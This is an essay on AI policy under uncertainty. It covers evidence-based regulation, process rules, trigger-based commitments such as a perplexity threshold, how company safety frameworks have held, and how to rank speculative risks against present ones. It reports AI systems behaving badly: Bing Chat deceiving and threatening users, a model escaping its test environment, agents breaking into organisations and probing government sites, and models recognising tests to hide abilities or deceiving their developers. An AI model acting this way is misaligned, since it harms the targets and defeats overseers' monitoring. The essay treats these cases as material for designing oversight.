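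OpenAI says policymakers face a "closing window" to establish lasting safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. This is a good reason to hurry if a government knows which safeguards work. If it doesn't, it can start with a less expensive step, such as a report. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, think AI could plausibly match humans at most economically useful cognitive work between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and they recommend that the President of the European Commission request a report on how to prepare. The report would waste little money if they are wrong about the dates, but it would take time that Europe may not have if they are right.

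### The call for evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the safety bill that Tokson supported. He said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. Members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Their demand is reasonable for a policy like the moratorium, because a government that restricts the wrong thing does harm and may leave the real danger untouched.

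*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes these statements and agrees that policymakers need evidence, but argues that the available evidence systematically misses some risks.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, which sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on what caused them. Companies also have legal reasons to keep quiet. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website's warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help someone sue the company.

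A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and this record made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings. If each flight had a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would still be 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or about 39%. Similarly, a few years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence that much more capable systems will be safe.

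Casper and colleagues also compare the demand for evidence with earlier campaigns to delay regulation. They print three unlabelled quotations and ask the reader to guess which concern AI. In one, a cancer doctor tells Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. Another is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. The third, which is about AI, is from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047.

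The wording is strikingly similar, but by 1965 the tobacco industry was resisting evidence that already existed. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will escape human control. The comparison is a good reason to check who benefits from delay. Casper and colleagues say, for instance, that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that their article did not disclose. But the comparison doesn't show that the request for evidence is mistaken.

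### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest on which rules should have to wait. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone a substantive rule. But they think ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules now, because a government that waits for evidence before requiring companies to disclose it may never get any.

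They propose fifteen measures:

| Subject | Measures |
|---|---|
| Government | An institute that researches AI risks and evaluates systems |
| Models | Registration of the most advanced models, even if nobody outside the company will use them; a description of their intended uses and basic facts such as their size |
| Risks | Internal assessments; independent assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring reports after release |
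| Operations | Records of security measures, of computing power and of procedures for shutting a system down |
| Accountability | Access to these documents for the authorities, with redacted versions for the public; power for courts to compare a company's documents with its competitors'; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |
| AI-generated content | Labels that identify it |

In February 2025, by their count, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts make such comparisons, and only the EU required monitoring reports after release.

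Developers may object that the paperwork is a burden. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts. This answer is less reassuring for small companies, though a rule could exempt developers who spend less than a set amount on training. Another objection is that the information might lead to harsher rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

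The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The seventeen researchers also called for incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that the seventeen gave regulators no particular role. An official can accept both arguments by adopting the reporting duties now and asking for more evidence before a moratorium. But the official still has to say how much evidence would be enough, because it is always possible to ask for more.

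### Writing a conditional commitment

A family whose house is near a river could carry their furniture upstairs whenever it rains, or wait until water comes under the door. It would be better to paint a mark on a post by the river and agree to move the furniture when the water reaches it. A trigger is a sign of this kind, which people name in advance and which brings an agreed measure into force. Someone writing one for AI has to specify:

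- **The sign.** This is something people can observe before the feared outcome, such as a capability or a type of accident.
- **The measurement.** The commitment has to say who takes the reading, how and how often, because otherwise each side can produce its own.
- **The threshold.** It should include a safety margin for errors and for the time it takes to respond.
- **The response.** Officials should draft the measure beforehand and say what would end it.
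- **The decision-maker.** Someone must have the power to declare that the reading has passed the threshold, and preferably nothing to gain from denying it.

The sign is useful only if rival scenarios predict different readings and it appears early enough to act on. The scores from the previous section show why. Audits scored +2 in the ordinary future and −800 in the extreme one, and the moratorium scored −50 and −200. Suppose the government adopts audits now and passes a law that brings in the moratorium if a certain sign appears. In the extreme future, the sign appears in time 80% of the time. In the ordinary future, it appears by mistake 10% of the time. The law then scores:

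- 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−50) = −3.2 in the ordinary future
- 0.2 × (−800) + 0.8 × (−200) = −320 in the extreme future

| Expected score | Extreme future 3% likely | Extreme future 12% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Audits only | −22 | −94 |
| Moratorium now | −54.5 | −68 |
| Audits, with a moratorium if the sign appears | −13 | −41 |

The conditional law is the best option in the table whenever the extreme future is between about 1% and 28% likely. Two officials who disagree about a moratorium today could therefore both vote for it. But if the sign appeared in only 10% of extreme futures, it would be no more common there than in ordinary ones, so seeing it would give the government no evidence about which future to expect. The law would then never outperform the better of the other two options.

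### A worked example

Many proposals use the computing power used to train a model as the sign, because it is easy to measure. Casper and colleagues accept it for process rules, where a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork, but warn that it is a poor guide to risk. Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power.

OpenAI's chief scientist proposes another sign in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He recommends measuring how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training. The model reads a text it hasn't seen and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gave probability *q* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *q*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so lower perplexity means better predictions. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as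 is usual, an average loss of 0.99 means the model gave the right token a typical probability of about 37%, and 0.70 means about 50%.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree not to pass a common limit until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. For example, they might first have to find a replacement for the current method of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

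The official could turn this into a trigger as follows:

| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Sign | A model's loss at the end of pretraining |
| Measurement | A public laboratory tests every company's model on the same secret collection of text |
| Threshold | 0.74 |
| Response | Nobody may train a model with a lower loss until outside testers have planted 100 hidden faults in the company's latest model and its monitors have found at least 95 |
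| Decision-maker | A regulator, which must publish the reading within fourteen days |

To choose the threshold, the official starts from the level where unknown abilities might appear and adds a margin:

threshold = danger level + (monthly fall in loss × months needed to respond) + measurement error

If the danger level is 0.70, loss falls by 0.01 a month, a response takes three months and readings can be wrong by 0.01, the threshold for acting is 0.74. The last three numbers are invented for the example. If loss falls twice as fast, the threshold rises to 0.77. Pachocki mentions an OpenAI model with a loss of about 0.76, so the rule would then apply immediately. Because a safety margin can change the decision from waiting to acting now, the official should expect people to dispute it.

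The sign comes early, because the laboratory can take the reading before the company finishes or releases the model. It is less useful for telling the rival scenarios apart, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect society slowly even if its capabilities advance rapidly, so a low loss wouldn't count against them. A better sign would be whether AI progress speeds up *because* AI does the research. *AI 2027* predicts that it will, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think the field is nowhere close to AI that repeatedly improves itself. OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026, but the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and computing power, and only partly to automation. A regulator would have to separate these causes, perhaps by making companies run comparable projects with and without AI.

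The two camps would also predict different results on the test that ends the restriction. If gradual correction works, as Barnett and colleagues expect, monitors should keep finding planted faults as models get stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect monitors to find fewer of them.

Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki admits in the measure. Companies test on different collections of text, so their figures are hard to compare. The measure also misses improvements made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates the size of this gap from models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on an index of capabilities rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models. A cap on perplexity might therefore slow progress by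 half at most. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the most advanced private models, especially if a cap made companies put all their effort into the later stages of training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures of intelligence. The official could follow this advice by adding a second trigger that doesn't depend on pretraining, such as an AI agent breaking into a real organisation's computers.

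### How developers' commitments have held

For some years, AI companies have been writing frameworks that set triggers for their own actions. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets measurable thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a threshold until the company has built sufficient safeguards.

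OpenAI has sometimes treated a threshold as met before it had proof. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk in cybersecurity as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*). In August, it said it could not rule out that a later model, Astra, had reached the higher "Critical" level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level and said it would give the model's full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers. It began releasing a restricted version two days later.

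This is how a cautious trigger should work when a test is inconclusive. But the highest warning level only delayed and restricted the release. And a promise about deployment could not have stopped the July 2026 break-in, because OpenAI had not released the models involved.

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may fall behind a careless one. But the new commitment is weakest in a close race, when companies have the most reason to skimp on safety.

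Accidents led to more pauses than thresholds did. In August 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after one escaped its test environment. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that month. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again after further incidents in September, and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. These pauses show that companies can stop expensive work at short notice, even with rivals close behind. However, OpenAI itself judged when its safeguards were good enough to restart.

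Anthropic has since moved back towards slowing down. In October it planned to write a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed pretraining of its next one by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company will wait fourteen days before using a newly trained AI to research future models. Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay. It will review its progress in January and extend the delay if it isn't satisfied, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d’IA*.

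In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to discover this in time. The promise doesn't specify what observation would change Amodei's mind, so outsiders can't tell whether he is keeping it.

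Anthropic has kept a more specific promise. In February 2026 it set a goal that by January 2027 it would find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed this goal in October, after comparing its automated system with the outsiders' results. Anthropic assessed its own work, but the goal had a deadline and a test. It was also a promise to build something, which is easier to keep than a promise to give up revenue.

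### How triggers fail

People can move a threshold when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic's change in February shows. New evidence justifies some changes, so a rule that nobody could revise would also be a mistake. A legislature could instead require a public explanation and a delay of, say, six months before any weaker threshold takes effect. It could also take the decision away from the companies. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company with both aims is poorly placed to judge whether its own model has become too capable.

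A test also stops measuring gains in ability once every new model gets full marks. Perplexity has a similar problem. Some of what people write is unpredictable, so no model can reach a loss of zero, and nobody knows what the lowest possible loss is. As models approach it, their loss will barely fall, but each small fall will represent a larger gain in intelligence. A margin of 0.04 that gave plenty of warning at first might then give very little.

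The sign may exist but stay hidden. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests, which could help them hide it. A company can also hide it by writing reports that satisfy the law but reveal little. Mowshowitz worries that companies could easily game the risk assessments Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but he says they have given less, partly to protect trade secrets. Surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers would make hiding harder, though neither helps if the model has deceived its own developers.

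The most serious possibility is that no early sign appears. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. In mathematics, a rapid series of answers to long-standing questions followed one upgrade to a model, and he thinks something similar could happen in deep learning research as soon as 2027. If AI research sped up that suddenly, the reading might go from safe to dangerous between two inspections.

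People who expect gradual change reply that a sudden advance in a laboratory would not immediately transform the world outside it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They recommend resilience, which means building institutions that can react quickly to unforeseen harms. They also plan to turn their project for comparing AI agents into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. Because they regard these capabilities as necessary but not always sufficient for large effects, they expect some time to pass between the warning and the effects.

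The reply is plausible for unemployment or fraud, which grow as more people use AI. It is less convincing for a system that escapes during development, as OpenAI's models did in July. Even if better security could have prevented that break-in, the official still wouldn't know how much warning a far more capable system would give.

Their disagreement with the *AI 2027* forecasters affects one number in the conditional law, the share of extreme futures in which the sign appears in time, which the example assumed was 80%. If the official gives the extreme future a 12% probability, the conditional law is better than an immediate moratorium only if that share is above about 43%. If the official gives it a 3% probability, the law is better than audits alone only if the share is above about 28%. Someone convinced that AI will improve suddenly could therefore accept every other number in the table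 and still want the moratorium today.

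## Ranking speculative risks against concrete ones

While waiting for a sign, the official still has to decide how to spend the budget. The inspectors who would measure AI models under the conditional law could instead test the software that hospitals buy. One such tool, for sepsis, has already missed two thirds of cases. To choose between these jobs, the official has to compare measurable harms with an outcome that nobody has seen.

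### Whether "speculative" is a reason to rank a risk lower

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They contrast it with nuclear war, where a 10% estimate for the next decade would mostly reflect uncertainty about decisions nobody has made yet. More research would do much less to reduce that uncertainty.

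Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and seizes the world's resources to do it. They doubt that anyone would give such a system power. A robot that took commands so literally might steal the first time its owner sent it to buy paperclips, and the owner would shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk speculative because researchers can investigate whether real systems would reveal the problem in this way.

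"AI as Normal Technology" also lists less spectacular risks, including bias, job losses, mass surveillance and a declining free press. It argues that these become far more important than the catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. This ranking depends on the paper's forecast, not on its definition of "speculative", so someone who accepted the definition but expected superintelligence by 2030 could reverse the order.

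*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, rejects speculative risk as a separate category. It argues that nuclear war has no objective probability either. A quarter of forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Someone who knew the whole future would give nuclear war and an AI catastrophe each a probability of 0% or 100%. Everyone else lacks facts that might be decisive, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AI will behave like an agent. The paper accepts that AI is the harder case, but only as a matter of degree.

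The objection about an all-knowing being is weak, because Narayanan and Kapoor are asking what research could find out. The other examples are stronger, because an AI catastrophe involves both sorts of uncertainty. Researchers can study whether training produces dangerous goals, but not whether a company will ignore its own safety tests in 2031. Narayanan and Kapoor's term "speculative" therefore fits some steps of a scenario better than the whole. The AI Futures Project adds that nobody has an exact model of how AI erodes social trust, a risk Narayanan and Kapoor list, and that AI might even improve social trust.

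The official can still use the label to decide what to research. The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that policymakers should not focus on speculative risks, but concedes that the two never explicitly recommend this. Narayanan and Kapoor do recommend more funding for research on AI's risks.

The AI Futures Project thinks setting speculative risks aside would be a mistake even if the category made sense. On 3 March 2020, Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about Covid. "Growthers" extrapolated from the spread of the virus in Wuhan, while "base-raters" thought the world rarely changes so fast and considered the worst scenarios unlikely. The growthers were right. But by the time Cowen wrote, doctors had seen the virus kill people and could estimate how fast it spread. Covid was therefore a concrete risk by this report's definition, which makes the case weaker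 support for acting on superintelligence.

Another possible reason to rank a danger lower is that it is far off. The AI Futures Project guesses from Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the Industrial Revolution that they expect anything like superintelligence to be 50 to 100 years away. It replies that people today wish earlier generations had acted on climate change, the US federal debt, antibiotic resistance and the housing shortage. Decades ago, someone could have named a remedy for each of these problems that would clearly have helped, such as building more houses, but there may be no such remedy for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project accepts that early action is worth less when it is less likely to work. Early action is worth even less if it might make the danger more likely.

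### Critics who put present harms first

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) ranks AI risks by the evidence for them and by how much anyone can do about them. It argues that claims of existential risk lack empirical support, and that governments should focus on job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power. It also warns that people may come to accept present harms as necessary to avert an apocalypse. The break-ins of 2026 have since provided evidence that AI agents can exceed their authority and attack real organisations, which is one step in the existential scenario, but not evidence for the later steps.

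A committee of the UK House of Lords also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe and noted that early-warning indicators were lacking. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports this view and argues that wealthy parties in the global North rank extinction first while remaining "ignorant of actual suffering" in poorer countries. It mentions the misinformation that people in Kenya faced even before chatbots. This argument does not show that the risk of extinction is small, since extinction would also kill people in poorer countries. But it is a good reason to check whose harms the official has counted.

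Evidence that a harm exists does not show that a government can reduce it. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared manifestos from a group that fears extinction, an investor who wants faster progress and an institute that studies present harms. They criticise all three for treating the future as largely fixed, and say some scholars of present harms consider those harms so entrenched that governance is futile. An official who agreed would find no programme worth funding, even though the harms are well documented.

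A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that people should stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price answers that the same institutions will have to deal with both kinds of risk, and people can care about both. He accepts that time and money are limited, but thinks separate programmes would waste more of them.

Even experts disagree about which risks should come first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came top with only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth out of 24, but twentieth when experts rated the severity of risks in their own fields. If an official divided a budget in proportion to such a list, the split would depend on how the survey question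 was worded.

### A comparison in lives

Suppose the official can pay for road barriers that will prevent 100 deaths. For the same money, an AI programme would try to prevent an outcome that would kill all 8 billion people. If the programme certainly helps, it matches the barriers when it lowers the probability of that outcome by

100 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1.25 in 100 million.

This is such a small change that almost any serious programme seems to be worth funding. But the calculation assumes that the programme helps. Let *q* be the probability that it lowers the risk and 1 − *q* the probability that it raises the risk by the same amount, *d*. The expected number of lives saved is then

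(2*q* − 1) × *d* × 8 billion.

If *q* is 51%, the first factor is only 0.02, so the change has to be fifty times larger to match the barriers.

| Probability that the AI programme lowers the risk | Change needed to match 100 lives |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 in 100 million |
| 75% | 2.5 in 100 million |
| 60% | 6.25 in 100 million |
| 51% | 62.5 in 100 million |
| 50% or less | No change is large enough |

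An effect of 62.5 in 100 million is only one in 1.6 million, as a supporter could point out, but a programme with an effect of this size saves an expected 5,000 lives if it helps and loses 5,000 if it backfires. Nobody can tell by judgement alone whether the chance of helping is 51%, which means 100 lives saved on average, or 49%, which means 100 lost.

Higher stakes do not solve this problem. Suppose the official also counts future generations and multiplies the value of survival by a thousand, as in some versions of Pascal's wager. A programme that is 51% likely to help then looks a thousand times better and one that is 49% likely to help looks a thousand times worse, but no harmful programme becomes useful. The size of the stakes matters once the official has good reason to think the programme helps. If the outcome would kill only a million people, the programme would have to change the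 outcome's probability by 8,000 times as much to match the barriers.

Road barriers can also backfire, but engineers can count the crashes before and after installing them. People disagree about whether the licence would raise or lower the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a few companies control powerful AI, many products will depend on the same model and share its faults, and fewer researchers will have the access needed to find them. The AI Futures Project asks whether a government could more easily tighten sanctions on terrorists in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It adds that most proposals it knows of would spare open projects and focus on large companies.

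The two arguments concern different dangers. With fewer developers, a government could respond faster to a danger it had noticed, but anyone would be less likely to notice the danger in the first place. The official needs to know which of these effects matters more for the licence, and a larger estimate of deaths would not help.

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe a security measure that might well have reduced security. The US government feared that criminals would use encryption to hide, so it restricted exports of encryption software and proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. For other measures, it is easier to judge whether they would increase or reduce security. Checking orders for synthetic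 DNA, for example, seems unlikely to help a terrorist make a virus.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Publicising the speculative risk of extinction would do harm if fear of it made people care less about bias or job losses. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third recruited 3,000 and 4,800 Americans, and the second recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain.

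Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely this was or how much it would matter. They rated all three only in the third experiment.

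Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. They did not reduce people's belief that AI could cause immediate harms, and in the first experiment that belief rose by 0.18 points. Every group in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

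In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, which found a small rise that could easily be due to chance.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes too far. Participants read a few headlines once, whereas the critics are worried about years of news coverage. Participants also did not have to divide a budget, so they could worry more about one risk without worrying less about another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise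 and regulators' attention.

Two other studies suggest that publicity about a distant outcome may not move public opinion much in either direction. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a survey that gave people forecasts placing the arrival of transformative AI between 2026 and 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for government help such as retraining. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They were looking for the message that would best mobilise the public, not for the largest risk.

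More research effort appears to go to present harms than to catastrophic misalignment. The AI Futures Project says that papers on subjects such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. It also cites Microsoft's figure of more than 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024, and estimates that all companies together employed about 125 researchers on catastrophic misalignment. That estimate is rough because it relies on a projection from 2022. We also can't infer from these figures how many people would have worked on present harms if nobody had talked about extinction.

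### Four earlier fears

Officials have faced this choice before with other technologies.

| Case | What people knew | What they did | What it cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Scientists could move genes between species, and nobody had seen this cause an outbreak. | Biologists paused some experiments, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions. | Months of delay and more expensive laboratories | No known outbreak, and US authorities later relaxed the rules. |
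| Ozone depletion, 1974–87 | Chemists predicted that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. | The United States banned most of the spray cans, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production. | New chemicals and equipment | Ozone loss proved real, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. |
| "Grey goo", 1986–2004 | An engineer imagined tiny machines that copy themselves until they consume all life. | British scientific academies reviewed nanotechnology and found no evidence that anyone could build them. | Little beyond reviews and public quarrels | Nobody has built such a machine. |
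| Large Hadron Collider, 2003–08 | Some people feared that particle collisions would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. | Physicists published safety reviews, and the collider went ahead. | Little beyond the reviews and some lawsuits | Physicists discovered the Higgs boson, and nothing terrible happened. |

In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments. Berg had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. At the Asilomar conference the next year, about 140 people agreed to restart most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. Researchers later put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that it infected mice far less easily than the virus itself. Such tests gave the authorities a reason to relax the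 rules.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would deplete the ozone layer, and British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, shortly before scientists announced results from research flights that firmly linked the hole to chlorine from CFCs. The evidence was incomplete when governments acted, but the chemistry was already well understood and measurements showed that ozone was falling. Some of the replacement gases turned out to warm the climate strongly, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well.

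The argument for the collider's safety was that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider can produce, and the Earth has survived. One objection is that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, while a slower one made by the collider might stay. Physicists answered by pointing to neutron stars, which have also survived and are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole.

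That extra argument was valuable because the first might have contained a mistake. The blogger behind *Don't Worry*, who co-wrote a paper on the collider, points out that the chance of an error in such an analysis can be much larger than the risk it calculates. Suppose the reviewers calculate a risk of one in a billion, but their reasoning has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times what they calculated. The blogger recommends using several independent arguments so that one mistake cannot invalidate them all.

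In all four cases, people could be fairly sure that the measure would not increase the danger it was meant to prevent. Stopping the collider could not have made a collider accident more likely, and producing less of the gases could not have destroyed more ozone. People mainly disagreed about whether the danger was real. The licence is harder to judge because people also disagree about whether it would make a catastrophe less likely.

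The cases people consider can also determine the lesson they draw. An official who remembers only ozone will want to act early, while one who remembers only grey goo and the collider will expect the fear to fade. Asilomar supports either conclusion, because nobody knows whether the precautions prevented an outbreak or were never needed. Advocates also choose different cases. The AI Futures Project uses Covid, though it mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet as a counterexample. Kapoor and Narayanan use encryption. Price uses the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers aimed for a risk of one in 100,000 while the programme's engineers estimated about one in 100. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that debates about whether AI will transform society are largely disagreements about the history of technology.

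Reassuring evidence can easily stop applying when conditions change. *Don't Worry* takes its title from a 1940 *Scientific American* article that reassured readers uranium would not explode. The chain reaction had died out in a French experiment, and most scientists thought the result held generally. Within five years, engineers had changed the conditions and built an atomic bomb. People were reassured about the collider because cosmic rays had already created similar conditions in nature, but there is no comparable natural evidence about superintelligence, and developers keep changing how AI works.

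To avoid choosing cases by their outcomes, the official could set a rule before looking at what happened, such as including every technological danger that a national science academy reviewed between 1970 and 2010. The rule would still leave out dangers that no academy thought worth reviewing.

### A procedure for ranking

The official can now rank the ways to spend the budget.

1. Compare specific measures of equal cost, not whole risks. Superintelligence could be the worst danger in the world and the licence could still be a poor way to spend money on it. Bias could be well documented and a particular training course could still do nothing to reduce it. For each measure, the official should write down the step it interrupts, the best estimate of its effect and the best reason to think it might backfire.

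2. Credit each measure with its benefits against both kinds of risk. Suppose testing hospital software would prevent 70 deaths, and would also train inspectors who could later find hidden faults in the most advanced models. To match the road barriers, the training has to be worth only another 30 lives, which means lowering the probability of extinction by 0.375 in 100 million on average. Shared measures therefore tend to move up the list. Even someone who agrees with Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, can give a measure credit for limiting the harm that companies do while they try to build one.

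3. Fund inquiry where the answer could change the decision. Take the AI programme that is 51% likely to help and either saves or costs 5,000 expected lives. Suppose a study could reveal which, before the official spent anything. There is a 51% chance that the official would then run the programme and save 5,000, and a 49% chance that they would build the barriers and save 100. This averages about 2,600 lives, compared with 100 without the study. Even a study that gave the right answer only 60% of the time would raise the average to about 600. By contrast, learning that the outcome would kill 8 billion people and not 7 billion would be worth a dozen lives at most.

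4. Set a review date. The Montreal Protocol requires governments to reassess its controls at least every four years, and they have tightened it several times. AI changes faster, so the official might choose one year. The decision should name the estimates to check, the person who will check them and what happens to the money if nobody does. If the licence is still as likely to backfire as to help after a year of research, the inspectors should go to the hospitals.
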